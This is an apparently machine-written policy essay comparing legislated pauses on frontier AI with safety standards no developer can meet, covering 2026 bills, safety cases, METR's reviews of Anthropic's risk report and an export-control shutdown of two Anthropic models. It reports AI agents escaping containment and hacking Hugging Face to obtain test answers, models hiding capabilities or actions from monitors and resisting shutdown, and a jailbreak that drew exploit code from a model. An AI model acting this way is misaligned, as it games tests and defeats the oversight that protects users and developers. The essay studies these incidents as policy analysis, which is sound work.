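# Halting Frontier AI Development: An Open Legislative Pause or a Safety Standard No One Can Meet

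## What it means to halt AI development by law or by safety standard

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A government can stop companies from building more capable systems in two ways. Its legislature can prohibit the work by law, or the government can require companies to prove safety before they begin, under a standard that none can currently meet. Either route can halt the same development, but they differ in who is accountable for the halt and what must happen before work can resume.

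Suppose a developer has finished designing its next model and wants to begin training it. Under the first route, Congress has passed a statute that forbids training runs above a certain amount of computing power until January 1, 2029. The developer's lawyers can quickly understand the statute, and there is no approval to apply for. The company can sue, lobby for repeal, or move its staff to other work and wait, knowing when the ban is due to end.

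Under the second route, the law allows a training run only if the developer gets a licence, and to get one it has to show an agency that the chance of a catastrophe stays below some threshold. Suppose a developer spends eight months on tests and files several hundred pages, and the agency replies that the evidence falls short. The developer tries again with better tests and gets the same reply, and so does every competitor. Frontier development has then stopped, although Congress never voted to stop it and the official who signed the refusals can truthfully say that the agency only judged applications.

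The statute in this example is an open pause, which is a halt that a legislature enacts explicitly, stating its scope and how it ends. The licence refusals together amount to a de facto halt, which is a stop that results from a standard, a licence condition or a withheld approval, without any law ordering it. A halting standard is a safety requirement that no developer can meet at the time it applies, whether or not anyone intended it to stop development.

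### Statutes, agency rules and courts

In the United States, both routes normally start in Congress. A statute needs majorities in the House and the Senate and the president's signature, or two-thirds votes in both chambers to override a veto. Congress can write the prohibition into the statute itself, or it can set a goal and leave the details to an agency. The agency usually publishes a draft rule, takes public comments, responds to the significant ones and issues a final rule, which binds companies much as a statute does. It then applies the rule to one application at a time.

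If someone sues, a court can strike down an act of Congress only for violating the Constitution, however costly or unwise the act is. A company challenging an agency rule can also argue that Congress never gave the agency this power, that officials skipped a required step, or that their reasoning does not fit their evidence. So a halt by statute, if Congress passes one, is open to fewer kinds of legal challenge than a halt by rule.

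*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier AI roughly as the US licenses aircraft designs, uses the term "approval regulation" for the agency route, in which a firm cannot sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of tests. One of its precedents is the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which Congress passed after a liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. The act required firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but the drug could go on sale if the Food and Drug Administration did not refuse it within 60 days. In 1962 Congress gave the agency 180 days and reversed the default, so that a drug could not be sold without the agency's approval. Under that rule, an agency can stop an industry by leaving its applications unanswered.

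### A scale of halts

Between a flat ban and an unanswered application there are several intermediate arrangements.

| Regime | What the developer faces | What lets training start again |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | A prohibition with no closing date | A new statute that repeals it |
| Open pause with an end date | A prohibition until a fixed day | The calendar |
| Open pause until rules exist | A prohibition until the government adopts safety rules | Adoption of the rules |
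| Approval under an achievable standard | An application that a careful firm can win | Good enough evidence from that firm |
| Approval under a halting standard | An application that every firm loses | A scientific advance, or a lower standard |
| Approval that is never decided | An application with no answer | An official's decision, a statutory deadline or a court order |

The scale runs from plain to obscure, which is not an order of severity, because a permanent ban and an unanswered application stop the same training run. Requiring approval under an achievable standard is not a general halt, and aircraft makers and drug companies work under such requirements every day. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed in 2026, belongs near the plain end, judging by its name alone. Near the obscure end, a de facto halt can happen without a safety standard, as when an export-control directive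 led to the shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

One regime can also turn into another without a vote. If Congress pauses training until an agency issues safety rules, and the agency issues rules that nobody can satisfy, the legislative pause ends but training remains halted. A standard that developers can meet at first can also halt development later, with no change to its wording, because the models have improved.

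### Affirmative safety and the safety case

Most licensing proposals rest on affirmative safety, the rule that a developer must show a system to be safe before going ahead. *Affirmative safety* (2024) frames it as a duty to present evidence that certain risks stay below thresholds set by a regulator. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, contrasts this with the voluntary policies that AI companies had begun to publish, which let development continue until tests found a danger. Miotti's proposal combines both routes to a halt. It would ban training above one computing threshold outside a single international project, and require affirmative evidence of safety for training between that threshold and a lower one. Miotti also concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". If that is right, training between the two thresholds would stop as well, at least at first.

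The usual way to present such evidence is a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. The developer writes it, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or a regulator decides. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, some regulators already have to approve a safety case before they license a facility. For the imagined developer, it would have four parts: an objective (the level of risk the system must stay under), arguments that the system meets it, the evidence behind those arguments, and a scope (who will use the model and with what safeguards). Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that the outcome is safe, not just that it followed every recommended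 procedure.

*Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the available arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is too weak to do serious harm (inability), that safeguards would stop it if it tried (control), that it could do harm but would not (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers judge it safe (deference). Inability is much the easiest to argue, but the argument fails once models are capable enough to do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues thought that safety cases for the systems of 2024 could rest on inability, and wrote that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of more dangerous systems reliably. A standard that every developer once met can therefore halt development without any change to its text, because growing capabilities can leave every developer unable to meet it.

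The later arguments are hard to make. In a worked illustration, Buhl and colleagues limit a system's risk of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths to one in ten million per year. A track record alone cannot show that a system meets this limit. If the yearly risk is constant and a system runs for *n* years without such an event, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk is below roughly 3/*n* per year. Showing that it is below one in ten million would take about 30 million years without such an event. The rest of the proof has to come from understanding why the model behaves as it does.

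That understanding is limited. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that no known safety case argues a model is harmless in any deployment because it is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its makers intended. The paper also re-examines a Google DeepMind safety case based on inability and finds that it was in effect a control argument, because it depended on oversight inside the company. Customers who buy the model do not get that oversight.

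### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The nearest thing to a trial run of all this is the *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in August. It argues at length that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not want. The argument is a chain of claims made with varying confidence: models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities, severe and pervasive misalignment that has gone undetected is "very unlikely", and harm from some other kinds of misalignment is "likely to be mitigated". Anthropic also lists weak points in the argument: the models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

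METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought it most likely that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

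Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. They did not set out to establish that the models were misaligned, and Anthropic was not applying for a licence. But the result is very informative about licensing, because whether the models passed would have depended on the standard. An agency that required only that the risk was probably low could have approved them, while one that required developers to rule out misalignment with confidence would have had to refuse. The approval would also have rested largely on the models' lack of capability, an argument that will not hold for better models.

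METR's work on a separate danger, the automation of research by AI, supports the same conclusion. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR had far more access to private data for the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

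A government also cannot count on the companies to stop themselves when there is too little evidence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's charge that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Chief executive Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

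### Three meanings of "impossible to meet"

People who call a safety standard impossible can mean quite different things, and the difference decides what kind of halt the standard produces.

A safety standard may be *impossible today*, meaning that no developer can meet it yet, but it is clear how one could with enough time, money and engineering. The halt then lasts about as long as that work takes. A standard may also be *impossible in principle*, meaning that no evidence could ever satisfy it. An example is a rule requiring proof that no user could ever do harm with a general-purpose model, a test that a kitchen knife would also fail. Such a rule is a permanent ban, even if developers can still apply for approval.

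The remaining possibility is that a standard is *not known to be possible*, meaning that nobody has met it and nobody has shown that it cannot be met. Proof that a very capable model is aligned seems to fall in this category. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and considers the companies' current claims too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works on such evaluations at METR, treats the whole matter as an open scientific problem. A halt that depends on solving an open problem has no predictable length, so the regulator cannot honestly say how long it will last.

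A single proposal can combine requirements that differ greatly in feasibility. Miotti suggests, purely as examples, that developers might have to show that tricking a model past its safeguards would cost more than $100,000, and that they know every fact encoded in the model. Testers could at least try to estimate that cost today, but nobody knows how to meet the second requirement, and it may be impossible.

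A developer may also be unable to tell from a refusal letter which problem it has. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) distinguishes a system that is not safe enough from one whose safety nobody yet understands enough to demonstrate. The developer should fix the model in the first case, but may have to wait for further research in the second.

### Halts that someone intends and halts that happen

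Two legislators could write identical safety standards for different reasons. One might want to halt frontier AI but lack the votes for a pause, and deliberately write a standard that no developer can meet. The other might choose a level of risk that seems tolerable, perhaps by analogy with nuclear power, and then discover that no developer can show that its AI meets that level.

A legislator who supports a safety standard to limit risk would license a developer that met it, probably with relief. One who supports it to halt development would look for a reason to raise the threshold. Since no developer may meet the standard for years, observers have to rely on weaker clues to the legislature's motive: whether the threshold came from an analysis of risk, whether officials can describe evidence they would accept, and whether the government funds research that would help developers comply. None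 of these clues is conclusive, and members of one legislature may well vote for the same clause, some hoping that developers will meet it and others hoping that they won't.

A proposal can also foresee a halt without aiming at one, so support for affirmative safety does not by itself reveal a wish to stop AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends strict affirmative safety for a single, centralised project because of the stakes. It observes that watertight safety cases may not be possible before very advanced models are trained, and explicitly concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead presents affirmative safety as a way to encourage phased releases and competition over better safety techniques, provided that the state builds the capacity to check companies' claims.

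### Six criteria for comparing the routes

The two routes seem to differ most on honesty, which is whether officials give the public their real reason for the halt. Accountability is whether voters can tell who decided on the halt and vote them out. Legality is whether the measure would survive in American courts. Predictability is whether the developer described at the start of this section, its investors and its researchers can tell what they may do and for how long. Durability is whether the halt outlasts lobbying and a change of government, though a halt that outlasts the reasons for it has also failed.

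Signalling value is what other countries can infer from a halt about a government's willingness to hold back. The criteria can conflict even within a single clause of a statute. For example, a fixed end date lets the imagined developer plan its next training run, but it also lets a rival government know when the halt will end.

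## How the 2026 proposals would start and end a halt

In 2026 members of Congress introduced three bills that would each stop some part of frontier AI work. In March Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would freeze the construction of AI data centers. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut models down. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a new licensing department. None has become law.

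| | S. 4214 | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the halt | Enactment | A finding by the Secretary of Homeland Security that a "covered incident" has occurred | Enactment |
| What it covers | Building or upgrading AI data centers | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, at firms earning at least $500 million from them | Superintelligence (ban) and systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (pause) |
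| Who decides | Congress | The secretary | Congress, then a new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| What ends it | A further law that expressly ends it | Nothing stated | For the pause, a fully staffed department with rules; for the ban, only repeal |
| Penalties | No fines or prison terms | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" |

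### The data center moratorium

Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called S. 4214 "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", but the bill would stop construction. From the day of enactment, nobody could start or continue building an AI data center or upgrading an existing one. The definition covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define, and any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or server racks that draw very large amounts of power. A developer could keep training models with the chips it already has, so the freeze would constrain it only when the next model needed more computing power than existing sites could supply.

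To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws ensuring that the federal government approves AI products before release and that workers share in the economic gains. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centers create union jobs without raising consumers' electricity bills or harming the environment, and that local communities can reject those data centers. One of the laws would have to expressly terminate the moratorium.

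Taken literally, the conditions for ending the moratorium are close to a halting standard that Congress sets for itself, since no statute can guarantee that a huge new data center will never raise anyone's electricity bill. But one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later one could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. In practice, the moratorium ends when there are enough votes to end it. That makes it an open pause, though it also points towards a safety standard, because its sponsors want federal approval of AI products to follow it.

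The export clause is stricter than the domestic one. The Secretary of Commerce would have to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for large-scale training anywhere, to every country without "comparable" laws. Few governments, if any, have laws that cover product approval, the sharing of AI companies' wealth and union labour on building sites. Unless the secretary interpreted "comparable" loosely, foreign governments could hardly meet the standard, and the clause would ban nearly all exports of AI chips.

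Enforcement is weak by comparison. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the permit condition would matter only to companies that expect to build again.

### Shutdown orders under the Kill Switch Act

The Kill Switch Act has sponsors from both parties, Ted Lieu of California and Nathaniel Moran of Texas. The bill appeared days after OpenAI disclosed an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models, as Politico reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). This seems to be the attack Axios described in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment.

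The bill lists four kinds of covered incident. One is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The other three don't require any harm. They are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A coding agent that loosened one of its own safety restrictions without permission could qualify. The secretary "may" issue an order, and the action must be "proportionate". With a trigger this low, a halt would depend more on whether the secretary wanted to act than on whether an incident had happened.

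It is unclear whether the bill would cover the attack that preceded it. Incidents count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults), and the OpenAI agents were in a safety exercise when they broke out. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not one. I expect most officials would find that an incident had occurred, though a company's lawyers could dispute that.

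An order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no test a company could pass to have it lifted. The company can petition within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the petition fails if the secretary has not replied after five days. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. A company that defied an order for a year could owe $7.3 billion. The shutdown would be reversible because the company must preserve the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training.

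Congress would receive a report on every order, with the company's name and the secretary's reasons. The public might see less, because the bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws.

The secretary would also update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems every year, and so control whom the bill applies to. As written, it applies to companies that offer models through a hosted service or something similar, and these companies can switch their models off. If the secretary extended the rules to companies that publish their weights, the shutdown requirement would be impossible to meet in principle, because no developer can shut down copies on other people's computers. A modest safety rule would then become a ban on releasing open models, without another vote in Congress.

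### Speed limits instead of a pause

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has taken a position between these bills and unrestricted development. In two essays on pacing, he proposes speed limits for AI development but rejects a full pause. The findings in S. 4214 quote him as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI if other countries slowed too.

A statute based on an essay's proposal for a speed limit would need an effective date, a penalty clause and a unit of speed. If Congress let each developer double its training computation once a year, a company could easily calculate what it was allowed to do. If the limit applied instead to gains in dangerous capability, someone in government would have to choose the tests, and a company might learn that it had broken the limit only after training the model. Depending on the unit, a speed limit can therefore be as plain as a dated pause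 or as hard to predict as a licence. Officials could also turn it into a halt by setting the permitted speed at zero.

### How the Sanders-Casar bill combines the two routes

Of the three proposals, only the September bill would order frontier development itself to stop. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would begin at once and apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. A developer can estimate how many operations a system will need before training begins. The pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

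Congress would therefore start the pause, and the executive branch would largely decide when it ended. This arrangement is less open than it looks, because a cabinet department needs money from Congress and a Senate-confirmed secretary, and it's hard to say when any large organisation is "fully staffed". Companies that dislike a regulator usually gain when it is short of money, but here an underfunded department would prolong the pause. AI companies would therefore have good reason to lobby for generous hiring, while the people most eager to stop AI would have reason to leave the department underfunded. Whether the Constitution allows Congress to delegate the decision to end a pause in this way is a separate question.

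Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that firms would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The strictness of this licensing system would depend on rules that nobody has written. In their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar promise model reviews that "ensure" safe and secure development. The department could decide what that means without a vote in Congress. If it required developers to confidently rule out misalignment, which none can yet do, the pause would continue as a series of refusals. Under a looser reading, companies might be training again within months.

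New York's legislature has already passed a safety standard that left the acceptable level of risk undefined. Its June 2025 version of the RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as roughly 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but put no number on "unreasonable". American courts have long applied that word in negligence cases by weighing a danger against the burden of avoiding it, and a vague word can stay usable as the technology changes. But no court has settled what yearly chance of 100 deaths is reasonable for a language model, so a careful developer could not have known in advance how much risk was allowed. Governor Kathy Hochul later signed the act with agreed amendments that made it mainly a disclosure law.

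The Sanders-Casar bill would leave the same question to a department instead of a court. Developers would benefit from getting their answer before releasing a model rather than in a lawsuit afterwards. But the department could also stop all of them at once by choosing a strict answer, while a court would rule on one company's conduct.

### Would the ban cover models that already exist?

The permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence, and the sponsors' wording has varied. In their September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar covered any system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. According to Stan, the bill introduced three weeks later covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

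The September 3 wording would very probably cover products already on sale. It does not specify which human AI should be compared with. If it means an average adult, the leading models already do as well or better at translation, programming, mathematics, summarising legal documents and much else, which is surely a broad range. The sponsors also wanted the new agency to supervise the destruction of superintelligence, so on this reading its first task would be to supervise the destruction of commercial products. The sponsors seem unlikely to have intended this, since Casar told reporters, according to Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs.

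Requiring a system to beat people in most domains helps, but someone still has to choose whether to compare it with the average adult or the best expert, and draw up the list of domains. The phrase "domains or tasks" makes counting harder, because a single domain such as programming contains thousands of tasks, and a model could beat people at most tasks on the list while losing to them in most domains. Current models may well qualify when compared with an average adult on a list of written tasks, but probably not when compared with the best expert in every field, or when the list includes running a business for a year. Until the department existed, prosecutors and judges would have to make these choices in cases that could end in a 20-year sentence.

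The ban also covers systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Proof is difficult because nobody can test for that ability by letting a system try. The September 3 summary broadened the category by counting the "undermining" of the US government as a form of disempowerment.

The rules for less drastic abilities are more confusing. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said the bill would ban systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". Under the summary issued the same day, the agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, which presumably means the repaired system could be kept. When the full bill came out, Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to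 deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Whether an ability is banned, removed or only watched for matters a great deal, because almost any chatbot can deceive a person if asked to play a liar. A strict ban on that capacity would be a halting standard inside the permanent ban, and it would cover systems far below the frontier.

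### One model under each text

Suppose a large American developer wants to train a new model with 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the Sanders-Casar pause. If one rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, the run takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $170 million, which also exceeds the $100 million threshold in the Kill Switch Act. At the same prices, a run of 10^25 operations would cost only about $17 million, so the pause would cover many models that the Kill Switch Act would not. That gap would widen as computing got cheaper, because developers could train larger models for less than $100 million while the pause's threshold stayed the same.

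Under S. 4214, a developer needs no approval for a training run if its existing data centers are large enough. If the run needs a new building or an upgrade, the bill itself prohibits that work, which "may not commence or proceed", and no official reviews the model in either case.

The Sanders-Casar bill would pause development on the day it is enacted, and a developer could point to the vote in Congress that stopped it. Once the department opens, adopts its rules and ends the pause, an official could still reject a developer's plan for not showing that the system will be safe. If the plan is approved and the developer trains the model, an official could still withhold approval for its release. Officials could make either decision without calling it a pause. If the finished model counts as superintelligence, the refusal to approve its release would be permanent.

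Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer could train and release a model without asking anyone. If the model hid one of its actions from the company's monitoring software some months later, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine "that a covered incident has occurred" and order a shutdown. The order might not apply to the developer, because the bill covers only companies that earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase refers to this particular model, the act would not cover the developer during the model's first year on the market, when there is no revenue from the year before. The order would stand if the phrase refers to the company's AI systems in general. The secretary could settle the question by rewriting the definition.

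Under the RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it, the developer itself would have decided whether releasing a model would create an unreasonable risk, and would have had to withhold the model if so. If it released the model, the state's attorney general could have gone to court and argued that the developer had misjudged the risk.

### Objections to the ban

The sponsors of the September bill are open about wanting a halt. Sanders's office presents the bill as holding companies to their own promises: Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development in some circumstances, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outgrew its safeguards. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes two supporters of the bill who work at AI companies, a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google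 DeepMind who spoke in a personal capacity. The report also says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, opposed the proposal on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. ITIF (2026) argued that banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. A licensing department that refused every application would sacrifice the same benefits, so this argument gives no reason to prefer a halting standard to an open pause.

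Casar acknowledged another objection, partly from the technology industry, that the United States should not impose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek such agreements but does not make the domestic pause conditional on them. An approval system that refused every applicant would leave the country just as exposed to foreign competition, although it would be easier to relax quietly if a rival pulled ahead.

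Some people who worry about superintelligence also withheld full support. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but called for a "more measured approach", according to Roll Call. Earlier that month, he had urged Presidents Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal. His position allows for some kind of halt, but not one that the United States declares alone.

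### What the wording leaves to officials

A bill's text shows who may block AI development, and sometimes what they must find first, but it is a poor guide to how often they will do so. The week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. If the bill had passed that week, Trump would have nominated the first secretary of the new department. That secretary could have issued minimal rules and approved every application, while a successor under another president could have approved none under the same statute. The Kill Switch Act would give a Secretary of Homeland Security just as much discretion, since it permits an order after an incident but never requires one.

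## The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models by export control

Even without these bills, the federal government has used an older law to take frontier models off the market. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that foreigners could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, only under a government licence. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

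The shutdown was far smaller than a pause on development. It stopped access to two finished models at one company for 18 days, and Anthropic could keep training their successors. The case shows that officials can shut down a frontier product within hours without a new law, but not that they could stop development for years in the same way. Commerce also never set a safety standard for the whole industry, so the case is only indirect evidence of what such a standard would do.

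### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in "this section" authorized a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models.

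That disclaimer covers only the section about the framework, and a later clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. Commerce relied on an export statute ten days later, so it did not formally breach the order, although a developer reading the order in early June would hardly have expected a licence requirement. Under another clause, nobody can enforce the order against the government, so Anthropic could not have sued over a breach.

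### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the directive after learning of the researchers' report.

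Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence, "until further notice", before transferring either model to any foreign country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, which included some of Anthropic's own staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story published by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

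American users needed no licence, but the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time for a product with hundreds of millions of users. It had to exclude everyone to be sure of excluding every foreigner. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who represented a company that sued over the order, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

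The two sides disagree about whether the letter came as a surprise. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no such request and calls the affair a misunderstanding, though it acknowledges that officials had verbally described a possible jailbreak. On June 18, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick to resolve this disagreement and to say whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to respond. One signatory, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the following month.

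### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally controls exports through public lists of the categories of goods, software and technology that need a licence, which exporters check for their products. BIS can also add a licence requirement for a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter.

When officials conclude that some kind of transaction is too risky, they tell the company privately that the transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without a draft rule or public comments. The company can apply for a licence or stop the transaction, and it risks penalties if it does neither. The requirement lasts until the department narrows or withdraws it.

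Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. Broader public restrictions often follow. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world, which was unprecedented.

Lutnick relied on two authorities, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows BIS to send an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services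 in certain countries, including China and Russia, or support their work.

The regulation is a poor basis for the letter. Anthropic needed a licence to serve even a nurse in Canada who uses Fable to plan a holiday and has nothing to do with Russian military intelligence. Lutnick also did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would support.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce could therefore impose the requirement alone, but granting Anthropic a licence would normally have involved the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which also review export licence applications. The four House members had written that the 2018 act requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology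 for control, and had asked whether the department complied. Kessler's answer about "is informed" letters in general does not settle whether it did, because Lutnick had invoked the act as well as the regulation.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

Suppose a programmer in Toronto sends Fable a question. The model's weights stay on an American server, and a few paragraphs of text cross the border. To require a licence for this, Commerce has to show that the model is controlled "technology" and that answering the question exports it. To require one for a foreigner inside the United States, Commerce needs the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing technology to a foreign person as exporting it to that person's home country. Commerce's case therefore depends largely on what counts as a release.

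Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable remotely is not an export. BIS explained in 2016 that neither a brief look at an item nor "potential access" to technology is necessarily a release, because the technology may stay hidden. Someone who uses Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code. BIS also does not treat sharing a program's object code, the version a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

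Commerce's own record supports the same conclusion. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that the House thought Commerce lacked this power, though legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already has.

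Two serious arguments support Commerce. The first is that access to a model can transfer some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained about Chinese companies doing this. The second is that the answers themselves may be controlled. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that this arguably covers instructions for a cyberattack. If Fable gave a foreign user working attack code, controlled information might well have crossed the border.

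The second argument would support controls on dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted the whole model. To justify a ban on every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably catch the dangerous ones, which was the fact in dispute. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible on June 15, before the text of the letter was public. Lawyers who wrote after reading it were more doubtful. Mayer Brown's lawyers say it is unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person on grounds tied to particular countries.

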